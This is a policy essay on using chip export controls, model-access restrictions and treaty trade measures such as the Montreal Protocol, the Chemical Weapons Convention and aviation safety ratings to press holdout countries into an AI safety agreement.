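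The last condition lets the government collect a quarter of the chips' value when they arrive for testing, because a presidential proclamation put a 25 percent tariff on these chips when they enter the United States on the way to foreign customers. Refusing an export licence normally costs the exporter money but the treasury very little. Here the treasury would also lose the tariff revenue, which gives the government a reason to approve sales it might otherwise refuse. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that the department approved H200 sales to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office appeared vacant.

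Many members of Congress disliked the new policy, and one bill would require 30 days' notice to Congress before each licence for China. But BIS made all these changes by regulation, so Congress did not need to vote to adopt or undo any of them. If member countries want a holdout to believe that a backstop will last, they probably need to put it in a statute or treaty that a single administration cannot suspend.

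### Chips in other countries' data centres

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export, because the machine stays where it is and the customer receives only results. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that American controls therefore did not stop a foreign data centre from renting chips to customers who could not legally import them.

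A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, closes much of this gap. It applies to the chips and leaves the older view of computing services partly in place. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

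Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At the speed MIRI's draft treaty assumes, 760 H100s could complete 10^24 operations in about two weeks. The draft would ban any larger training run, so the American limit is loose by its standard. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work across connected sites.

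BIS has less power over data centres that already serve Chinese customers, because their chips have arrived. It gives them 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". An operator that plans to keep buying new chips has good reason to comply, but the threat is much weaker against one that exists mainly to serve a single Chinese company and doesn't expect to grow.

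The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a risk that buyers will re-export them. Purchases by companies with an American parent are exempt, subject to monthly reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or blacklisting.

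This part of the policy comes closest to enforcing safety minimums on countries that do not join, since a country's treatment may depend on how its own government behaves. Malaysia could presumably get better treatment by policing its data centres more closely, but China has no such option. The exemption for American companies gives countries less reason to cooperate, because it favours those companies over Malaysian and Singaporean competitors, however careful the competitors are.

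BIS (2026) says that the rule protects national security and that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, by Dille (2026), calls it the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. The scandal concerned Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing chips to China. Remote rental had been lawful and widely known for years before the scandal.

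### How many chips reached China anyway

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 660,000 H100 chips, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. This combines two estimates. For the first, Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations about chips that went missing outside China, discounted the doubtful allegations and scaled up the total to account for undiscovered cases, which gave about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of sellers inside China by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000.

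It compared its figures with two earlier ones, from the think tank CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk:

| H100-equivalents smuggled | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
| Total through 2025 | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 663,000 |

The CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used much of the CNAS method for its count of sellers. That method relies on thin evidence. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces and described the sellers' stock figures as patchy and likely unreliable.

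Two cases make up about nine tenths of the diverted computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment through a front company. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million of it reached China, though prosecutors seem to believe at least half of the total did. In the other, Nvidia checked on 136,000 chips that the company Megaspeed had imported and could not find about 50,000 of them, according to *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. If Nvidia is right, Epoch AI's estimate is probably somewhat too high, although its model allowed for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

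Customs records provide a partial check on smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap does not prove smuggling, but it is large and in the direction smuggling would produce. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), from the non-profit C4ADS, used Chinese government records as well as trade data and concluded that restricted chips were still reaching China in September 2026.

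Smuggling on this scale is unsurprising because selling the chips is legal inside China, so enforcement falls almost entirely on the exporting side. Mayer Brown expected BIS to receive at least $10 million in 2026 to enforce the chip restrictions, or 0.4 percent of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case.

An AI agreement would face the same difficulty with any holdout unwilling to cooperate. Smuggling is a smaller problem if members only need to keep a holdout well behind, since a few hundred thousand smuggled chips would not close the gap. It is much more serious if they need to prevent even one dangerous training run. MIRI's draft would require inspection of any cluster larger than 16 H100s, and smugglers may have moved tens of thousands of times that number.

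### Did the controls slow Chinese developers?

Epoch AI estimates that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 through legal imports and domestic production. Adding an estimated 660,000 smuggled ones brings the total to nearly 1.9 million, a little under a tenth of the world's stock. The American developer xAI alone had about a third as much as all of China. Even at the upper end of the smuggling estimate, China would have had only about an eighth of the world's AI compute.

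These figures exclude the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald, who co-wrote the earlier CNAS estimate, thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of the AI compute available to China. The November 2026 rule could therefore have a large effect if BIS enforces it.

Without controls, Chinese companies would almost certainly have bought far more American AI chips. Nvidia held about 95 percent of China's AI chip market in 2022, and the companies had the money. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Chinese developers have an interest in saying this, since it supports the case for lifting the controls. But their willingness to pay smugglers well above the normal price suggests the shortage is real.

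The effect of the controls on Chinese models is harder to see. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if American companies halted development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. At the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues cite, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute should be about two years behind. The comparison is rough, because a country's total stock of chips is a poor guide to how many one developer can use for training. Still, Chinese developers seem to be closer to the leaders than would be expected from their supply of chips.

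Chinese developers can concentrate their chips on a few models and learn from published research. They may also have learned directly from American models, which chip controls do not prevent. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has accused DeepSeek and others of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

A shortage of compute may also affect a country's best model less than it affects how much its companies can do with that model, since they need chips to run experiments and serve customers as well as to train. This would be a problem for a safety agreement, because some of the worst risks depend on whether anyone in a country that hasn't joined can build a dangerous model at all. The chip controls may have had less effect on that than on how widely Chinese companies can sell their products.

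### Minerals, lost sales and Chinese chips

China has also restricted exports of metals whose supply it dominates. In 2023 it introduced export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In December 2024 it banned exports of both to the United States, a day after Washington tightened the chip controls. On 9 October 2025 it announced much broader controls on rare earths, a group of metals needed for magnets and many electronic components.

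The October measures followed the Affiliates Rule, a new American restriction that extended BIS's trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, the United States suspended the rule for a year, until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). In return, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025), China suspended the October controls and agreed to issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users.

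The United States gave way after the Affiliates Rule had been in force for only six weeks. Something similar happened to the undertaxed profits rule, though in that case it was other countries that gave way. A coalition that withholds chips from a large holdout should expect that country to withhold something in return, so members would need stockpiles or other suppliers before they started.

China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell to 9 percent in the company's 2026 financial year, according to Mills, partly because its sales elsewhere grew quickly. By May 2026, Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter assumed no sales of data-centre chips to China. Nvidia had lobbied to sell more. Members of a safety agreement could expect similar pressure from their own exporters, and it would grow each year the holdout stayed out.

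In the longer term, the controls may lead China to stop needing American chips. Mills reports that Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of China's market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share had dropped to 55 percent. Critics of the controls conclude that Washington has created a rival by removing the strongest competitor from the home market of companies such as Huawei. Those companies now fund research with revenue they might otherwise have struggled to earn.

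Defenders answer that the controls slowed China's progress. Market share is not evidence of quality when the best imports are illegal, and China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before 2022. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that controls on chipmaking equipment make it costly for China to produce chips in the numbers frontier AI requires. The software for Chinese chips is also buggy and poorly documented, so developers still prefer Western chips when they can get them. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which BIS also restricted in December 2024, probably limits production further.

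Both views can be partly right, because a ban on chips creates customers for Chinese chipmakers while a ban on chipmaking equipment makes it hard for them to supply those customers. The defenders have the stronger case for now, since Chinese production has not made up for the missing imports. The critics may be proved right later. Once China can make its own advanced equipment and memory, the United States will have lost the chokepoint for every purpose, including a future safety agreement. Using it early for national security is likely to speed up that loss.

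### What China would have to do to get the chips

No change in Chinese safety law would end the controls. The January 2026 rule reflects American officials' priorities. It requires applicants to answer questions about military users, remote access, supplies to American customers and the physical security of the chips, but not about whether the buyer tests its models for dangerous capabilities. BIS could easily add that question to the form, but would find the answer much harder to check because it cannot send inspectors into Chinese laboratories without Beijing's consent.

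China's responses to the controls are therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a conditional offer. It had no way to comply, so it could only retaliate, look for substitutes or bargain. However, the 2025 agreement does show that Beijing will give something up to have an American restriction lifted.

China's response to the offer of more chips is less encouraging. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips* cites a CNAS estimate that the January rule would permit sales equivalent to 900,000 H200s. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000, less than 5 percent of that, had entered mainland China by November 2026. American licensing may explain some of the shortfall. But Mayer Brown noted in January that Chinese customs had reportedly stopped clearing H200s and that officials had told companies not to buy them unless necessary.

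A government can refuse chips that its own companies badly want. China's government may have wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers or doubted that American supplies would last, a reasonable doubt after the previous year's reversals. Either way, members of an AI agreement could not assume that a promise of chips would persuade a holdout to adopt a safety test. They would have to make the offer before the holdout decided to do without the chips, and convince it that they would keep their promise.

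### The order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department tried to control access to models themselves. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, was for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

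The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Two weeks later the department allowed a group of trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5. It lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards.

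Members of an AI agreement might want to deny their models to users in a holdout, as MIRI's draft suggests. They could do this much faster than they could cut off chips, because a developer can switch off access to a model on its own servers within hours. But they would first need a way to identify users, or they would shut out their own citizens too. They would also have to consider which other models were available. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had in the Amazon report, so the order did little to keep that particular ability away from foreigners.

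The department's legal authority was also doubtful. Under American law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as an export even if it happens in the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a prompt is a release, because the user never sees the model's weights or source code. The government could reply that a rival might use the answers to train a copy, but the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner a finished computer program as this kind of export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

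Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the order applied to foreigners of every nationality, even though one of the provisions the department cited concerns military intelligence in specific countries such as China and Russia. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

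Unlike the chip controls, this order ended after Anthropic had improved its safeguards. It still wasn't a safety minimum, because the department had published no standard for Anthropic to meet and because the order pressured an American company rather than a foreign government. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models for testing, and asked for laws that would apply equally to every frontier developer.

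The AI Diffusion Rule would have given the department a firmer basis, because it created a category of controlled goods for the weights of advanced models, but the November 2026 rule abolished that category. Mayer Brown had suggested in June that BIS could instead publish technical thresholds for the models that concern it, so that developers would know in advance which models might need a licence.

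## Treaties that restrict trade with non-members

The American chip controls offer China no way to comply. Treaty members can instead agree to stop trading with outsiders and state what an outsider must do to resume the trade. Brack and Gray (2003), in *Multilateral Environmental Agreements and the WTO*, counted almost 30 environmental agreements that restrict trade in particular products. The best known is the 1987 Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, which every country has joined. The Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the models for the middle-power AI proposal, has similar rules.

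### Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and electronics factories. They destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it escapes, so a new factory in a country outside the treaty could cancel out a closure in a member country. The original Montreal Protocol required members to halve production and consumption by 1998. Members later agreed to phase out CFCs completely, by the end of 1995 in developed countries and by 2010 in developing ones.

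The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* gives the current text of the Montreal Protocol's rules on trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing CFCs and halons (fire-fighting chemicals) from non-members on 1 January 1990, a year after the Protocol took effect. They had to stop exporting these chemicals to non-members three years later.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol barred only developing countries from exporting the chemicals it controlled to non-members. Other members faced an accounting rule, which the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains. A country's official consumption was its production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 it could no longer subtract exports to non-members. If a member made 100 tonnes of CFCs and sold 20 to a non-member, its official consumption would be 100 tonnes instead of 80, and it might have to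 cut its own use to stay within its limit. Exporters therefore had a reason to persuade their customers to join.

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol also covers finished goods. A list of products containing CFCs or halons, including refrigerators, vehicle air conditioners, aerosols and portable fire extinguishers, took effect in May 1992. Members then had a year to ban imports of these products from non-members.

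Another paragraph of the treaty allowed members to restrict goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them. This could have covered goods as varied as computers and flash-frozen food. In 1993 an expert panel advised against it, because inspectors could detect traces in some goods only at great expense and would find none in electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. Members accepted the advice and have never used the option.

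A non-member can be exempted from the bans if it submits data and a meeting of the members finds that it fully complies with the Protocol's limits. A committee of ten governments examined the data and judged which non-members deserved the exemption, according to IIASA (1996), a research institute in Austria. An AI agreement would need a similar exemption for Taiwan, where TSMC is based, because most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state that can sign treaties. The Protocol's exemption applies only to a "State", so the drafters of an AI agreement would have to word theirs differently.

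Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol applies chemical by chemical. A country that has joined the Protocol but not ratified an amendment counts as a non-member for the chemicals that amendment added. This let members tighten the treaty repeatedly while keeping pressure on earlier signatories to ratify each new version. An AI safety minimum would need a similar rule, because any list of dangerous capabilities would soon be out of date.

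### Ratification and the South Korean case

By September 1997, 163 countries had joined the Montreal Protocol. The 24 that had not joined had a combined population of about 120 million and included no significant producers. Membership became universal when Timor-Leste joined on 16 September 2009, according to IISD (2009), a Canadian research institute. Countries were slower to adopt the amendments, as shown by the OECD's count and two later counts in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XX/1* (2008) and *Decision XXI/1* (2009).

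| Number of ratifications | September 1997 | November 2008 | October 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 163 | 193 | 196 |
| London Amendment (1990) | 116 | 189 | 193 |
| Copenhagen Amendment (1992) | 72 | 184 | 190 |
| Montreal Amendment (1997) | – | 167 | 178 |
| Beijing Amendment (1999) | – | 144 | 160 |

South Korea is the OECD's main example of a country that joined the Montreal Protocol because of its trade rules. Korea's production of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from 36 percent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 percent in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates of the cost of switching to other chemicals were far higher than the aid Korea could expect. But it had exported electronics worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and the Protocol threatened its access to the American and European markets. Korea joined in February 1992, according to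 the UNEP Ozone Secretariat.

The OECD infers Korea's motive from these figures and does not quote the Korean government. It also lists other reasons any country had for joining, such as public concern and technical help. The inference is still good, because Korea had little to gain financially and later agreed not to draw on the Protocol's aid fund.

Much of the Montreal Protocol's trade threat to Korea turned out to be empty. A finished circuit board that was cleaned with CFCs contains none, so only the proposed ban on goods made with CFCs would have blocked it, and members dropped that proposal the year after Korea joined. An AI coalition might benefit from similar uncertainty if it threatened to restrict products made with untested models before anyone knew how to identify those products. However, countries that refuse to join may take such a threat less seriously because they can see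 that the Protocol's members dropped theirs.

Brazil and Chile joined in March 1990, according to LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*. They joined less than three months after the import ban began and about three months before members agreed to create the aid fund. The timing is consistent with a response to the trade rules, but joining early also gave both countries a say in the negotiations over the fund.

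### Why the threat was credible

Because trade bans are costly to impose, governments often threaten bans they would rather not carry out. The economist Scott Barrett argues that threats usually become less credible as they become more severe. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett 2008) describes the Montreal Protocol as an exception because its trade restrictions prevented leakage. Members that had closed their CFC plants wanted to keep out CFCs from elsewhere, whether or not the non-members ever joined.

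Suppose, with invented numbers, that country A has phased out CFCs and can import cheap refrigerators containing them from country C, which has not joined the treaty. Banning these imports costs A's shoppers 3 units but saves A's manufacturers 4 units of profit. Because C's factories then make fewer refrigerators, A also avoids ozone damage worth 1 unit. A therefore gains 2 units overall by carrying out the threat, and C can work this out. If C's refrigerators neither competed with A's nor damaged the ozone layer, the ban would cost A 3 units with no offsetting gain, and C could ignore the threat.

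Barrett writes that members never had to impose the restrictions. This is slightly overstated, since the import ban took legal effect in 1990, before China, India and South Korea had joined. All three had joined by 1993, when the ban on finished products was due.

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had a very different penalty. A country that exceeded its emissions limit by 100 tonnes in one period had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next. But it also had to consent to its next limit, so it could hold out for one generous enough to offset the penalty. Barrett concludes that the penalty could not work because countries had to impose it on themselves.

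Enforcement can also lead negotiators to weaken a treaty's requirements. Barrett thinks a treaty has to get countries to join and comply while requiring them to change their behaviour substantially, and that solving one of these problems often makes another worse. After the United States rejected Kyoto, for example, Canada and Japan ratified only once they had won generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests and land, so more countries took part but they had to do less. An AI agreement with a strong trade ban could easily end up with a very weak safety test.

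By Barrett's reasoning, a threat to refuse untested AI models is more credible than a threat to withhold chips. Refusing the models would protect members' developers from competitors who had saved money on testing. Withholding chips costs members' companies sales, which is why Nvidia has lobbied against it. The Montreal Protocol avoided most of this conflict because the companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the replacements, but Nvidia has no equivalent product to sell to countries that do not join.

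Barrett doubts that trade restrictions would work as well for climate change as a whole. Governments would have to calculate the emissions behind each product or use blunt penalties, such as the uniform tariff in Nordhaus's climate clubs, which might only start a trade war. Barrett therefore recommends separate agreements for individual gases and industries, each enforced in whatever way suits it. For AI, this might mean a chip agreement among the few countries that make chips and a separate testing agreement that more countries could join.

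### Substitutes, money and American support

Replacing CFCs turned out to be much cheaper than industry had predicted. American companies argued in the 1980s that they had no economically viable alternatives. But the chemical company DuPont said in October 1986 that, given suitable incentives, some could be on the market in volume within five years. Some replacements saved money. Texas Instruments saved more than $300,000 a year by changing how it made electronic goods so that circuit boards needed less cleaning.

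Barrett concedes that conditions for the ozone treaty were "unusually favourable". Ozone depletion harms every country, and preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the cost of new chemicals. It is much less clear that governments would see an AI safety minimum this way, especially if it required them to give up their strongest models. But cheap substitutes don't fully explain Korea's decision, since its early cost estimates were high.

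Money was more important for the largest developing countries. India and China made clear that they would join only if they received adequate aid. At a meeting in London in June 1990, members agreed to pay developing countries' extra costs. They set aside $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and added $80 million to cover India and China. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and most other developing countries also joined after the London meeting.

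In *Multilateral environmental agreements, trade and development*, Neumayer considers this aid decisive for the Protocol's success. The evidence is strongest for compliance, because many poor countries lacked the staff and equipment to meet their targets. Neumayer admits that the aid's effect on countries' decisions to join is nearly impossible to separate from the effect of the trade threat.

The OECD's explanation depends on both the trade bans and the aid. A country with a large home market could make its own CFCs and do without trade with members, so the bans alone would not have been enough to bring in India or China. Once aid had brought them in, the remaining non-members had almost no one left to trade with. The United States and China also have large home markets for AI, but $80 million would be trivial compensation for giving up a frontier model.

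Paying holdouts can also encourage the activity a treaty is meant to limit. According to the OECD, the fund encouraged some countries to build new capacity for ozone-depleting chemicals quickly, so that they could claim more compensation. A government could start a risky AI training programme for the same reason.

Early American support may have mattered most. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978 and then proposed international controls. In 1986 it used 364,000 tonnes of CFCs and halons, weighted by the damage they do to the ozone layer, compared with 343,000 in the European Community, 46,600 in China and 2,390 in India. The founders could therefore prevent most of the damage by regulating themselves, and they controlled the markets that exporters elsewhere needed. The founders of an AI agreement could not do the same without the United States and China.

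*Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023) points out that surprisingly few rigorous studies have examined cause and effect in the Montreal Protocol. It found that countries with more regional trade agreements ratified the Protocol's amendments sooner, particularly when those agreements had clauses on ozone-depleting chemicals. This supports the view that governments ratify environmental treaties partly to protect their trade. But the evidence is about trade agreements in general, and most of the countries studied had already joined the Protocol.

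Article 4 seems to have been effective against medium-sized countries that depended on exports, such as Korea, once the largest economies backed the treaty. This is not evidence that a trade threat could get one of those largest economies to join.

### Members that break the rules

Barrett warns that trade penalties have to cover members that don't comply, because otherwise countries could avoid the penalties by joining and then not complying. Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol largely does not cover such members. When Russia, a major producer, missed its targets in 1996, the other members mainly recommended more aid, though Russia restricted its own exports. In 1997 members rejected a proposal to ban trade with any member that failed to set up a licensing system for ozone-depleting chemicals. Lundberg and colleagues cite more recent evidence that China increased its production of one CFC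 in violation of its commitments.

CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, is stricter. Neumayer explains that if a country persistently fails to comply, members can suspend trade with it in the species concerned, in effect treating it as a non-member. An AI agreement would need a similar power to deal with a government that passed a testing law and then ignored it.

Smugglers also exploited the Montreal Protocol's different deadlines. Developing countries could still legally make CFCs after rich countries had stopped, and owners of old refrigerators and air conditioners in rich countries still wanted them. By 1997 illegal trade had reached an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year, some of it new CFCs labelled as recycled. Members responded by requiring licences for imports and exports. CFCs were easier to control at the source than ivory, because they came from a small number of factories,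 while elephants can be poached by anyone with a gun. Advanced AI chips also come from very few factories, but they are far easier to hide in luggage than cylinders of gas are.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production and use of chemical weapons. It took effect on 29 April 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees it. OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* describes three lists of chemicals, called schedules, with stricter rules for those that pose a greater risk.

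| Class | Example | Trade with non-members | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent with almost no peaceful use | Banned | April 1997 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Banned in both directions | April 2000 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a former weapon now used to make plastics | Members may export with a certificate | April 1997 |

OPCW's *Implementation of Restrictions on Transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2000) marks the end of the three-year delay that gave other countries time to join before they lost access to Schedule 2 chemicals. Non-members can still import Schedule 3 chemicals, but their governments must certify that buyers will use them only for permitted purposes and will not pass them on, and must name the end users. The treaty required members to consider stricter measures by April 2002, as a later OPCW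 decision recalls, but they have not banned this trade. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the Convention makes no exception for a non-member that complies in practice.

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect with 87 members. The United States had ratified it only four days earlier, after American chemical companies lobbied the Senate for it, partly because they expected to lose exports if their country stayed out. This is some evidence that a trade rule can persuade even a superpower to join a treaty when the companies that would lose business have political influence. However, the American government had helped negotiate the treaty, and the president already wanted to join.

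By July 2023 the Convention had 193 members. Israel had signed without ratifying, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had not signed. Egypt has long objected to Israel remaining outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and access to industrial chemicals does not address that objection. Syria joined in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. International investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had kept using chemical weapons. The trade limits seem to have mattered little to governments with strong military reasons to stay out or cheat.

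Not all members enforce the limits. OPCW (2024) reported that only about two thirds of members had full legislation on reporting transfers of the listed chemicals. A non-member may be able to buy them through a member whose customs service does not check.

An AI agreement could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's graded lists by banning the supply of the most dangerous systems to non-members and requiring certificates for the rest. But the worst chemicals have few peaceful uses, so members lose almost no trade by banning their sale, whereas the most capable AI models are usually also the most useful. A frontier model might be dangerous enough for Schedule 1 but have the wide commercial use of a Schedule 3 chemical.

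### A review of 224 studies

Both of these treaties are famous, so they are an unreliable guide to how treaties usually perform. Steven Hoffman and others examined a much broader sample in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. They then statistically combined the results of the 82 higher-quality studies in a meta-analysis.

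Poirier and Hoffman's review, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on other subjects, such as the environment and human rights, mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature under negotiators' control that seemed capable of improving these treaties, and the review suggests them to policymakers. It also found that successful treaties worked mostly by changing what governments regarded as normal, and less through slow legal processes.

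Trade treaties may do better because they are easier to enforce, as Barrett explains. When the United States imposed illegal tariffs on steel in 2002, the European Union threatened tariffs on American goods such as Florida citrus fruit, and the United States backed down. As the injured party, the European Union could retaliate directly and had a strong interest in doing so. No government would have such a direct interest in punishing a country that skipped an AI safety test.

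The finding on enforcement is more relevant to an AI agreement, but it defines enforcement broadly. The team's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, counts "naming and shaming" as enforcement alongside fines and legal penalties, so negotiators can't use the result to choose between a trade ban and a critical report. Governments also tend to accept strict enforcement when they already intend to comply, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is.

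The underlying studies have similar problems because countries choose which treaties to join. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* (2022) highlighted a finding that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had probably increased child labour. The treaty may have had that effect, but governments that joined may also have begun to count working children more carefully.

The review measured whether treaties achieved their aims and did not test whether trade threats persuaded outsiders to join. That question will be difficult to study using the Montreal Protocol, because every country has joined, leaving no non-members for comparison.

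## Country ratings in aviation, shipping and finance

A government can escape most of the Montreal Protocol's trade bans by joining and then doing very little. Authorities in aviation, shipping and finance try to prevent this by grading how well each country applies the common rules. Trager and colleagues modeled their proposed AI certification body on all three. A country with a poor grade can lose flights or foreign capital, and its ships can be delayed in port, but these penalties are useful only if the country then regulates better.

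### Grades for aviation regulators

In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel on its approach to New York and crashed on Long Island. Investigators found that the pilots had not properly declared an emergency and that the airline had not followed the flight after takeoff, according to AIN's *U.S. Safety Ratings of Foreign Countries Are Meaningless* (2012). The crash led the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to start assessing foreign regulators instead of individual airlines, according to an FAA order.

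The FAA applies the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation. *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* lists eight elements that the FAA checks, including aviation law, trained staff, regular surveillance of airlines and the ability to resolve safety problems. The FAA rates a country Category 1 if it meets the standards and Category 2 if it does not. Before the FAA decides, the country can present evidence that it has corrected the faults.

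Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones. American airlines must stop selling seats under their own flight codes on those airlines' planes. The FAA's policy statement in the Federal Register (2022) made the freeze start earlier, when the FAA notifies a country of its concerns. The rating doesn't apply to the country's domestic flights, but the regulator that has to improve usually supervises those too.

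The freeze can be expensive for a country's airlines. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021 and restored its rating in September 2023, after sending experts several times to help, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). An interviewee told Courthouse News that Mexican airlines' share of the market between the two countries had fallen from about 35 percent to between 16 and 18 percent, and suspected that the United States had intended this. The pandemic probably caused some of the loss, since it had put one large Mexican airline into bankruptcy protection and another out of business.

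Mexico had also lost its rating in 2010 because it had too few flight inspectors, according to Airport Industry Review. It regained the rating within months that time, but the improvement evidently didn't last. Among other countries, India took a little over a year to recover from its 2014 downgrade, Malaysia nearly three years and Indonesia more than nine.

The FAA's main evidence that the programme works is that two thirds of the regulators it first assessed had deficiencies, whereas 90 percent of rated countries had Category 1 by 2022. This comparison overstates the programme's success, because the FAA removes inactive countries from the list and assesses a new country only after one of its airlines applies to serve the United States. A weak regulator can therefore drop out of the figures without improving. Still, Mexico and Malaysia had to correct specific faults to regain Category 1.

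The European Union can go further by banning all of a country's airlines, including their existing flights. Its November 2008 list named 169 airlines, including every airline from nine countries (Werfelman 2009). An expert quoted in the article thought the list had made governments take other safety evaluations more seriously. Indonesia was on the EU list and had a Category 2 rating from the FAA at the same time, so its airlines faced restrictions in two of the world's largest markets.

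Flying became safer in most of the world over the same decades, partly because aircraft improved, so none of this proves that the ratings reduced crashes. Even a highly regarded regulator can miss a dangerous design. The FAA itself certified Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Politics may also influence the grades. The AIN column raised the possibility in 2012 that India had kept Category 1 because it was strategically important to the United States. The FAA downgraded India less than two years later, so any such protection was temporary.

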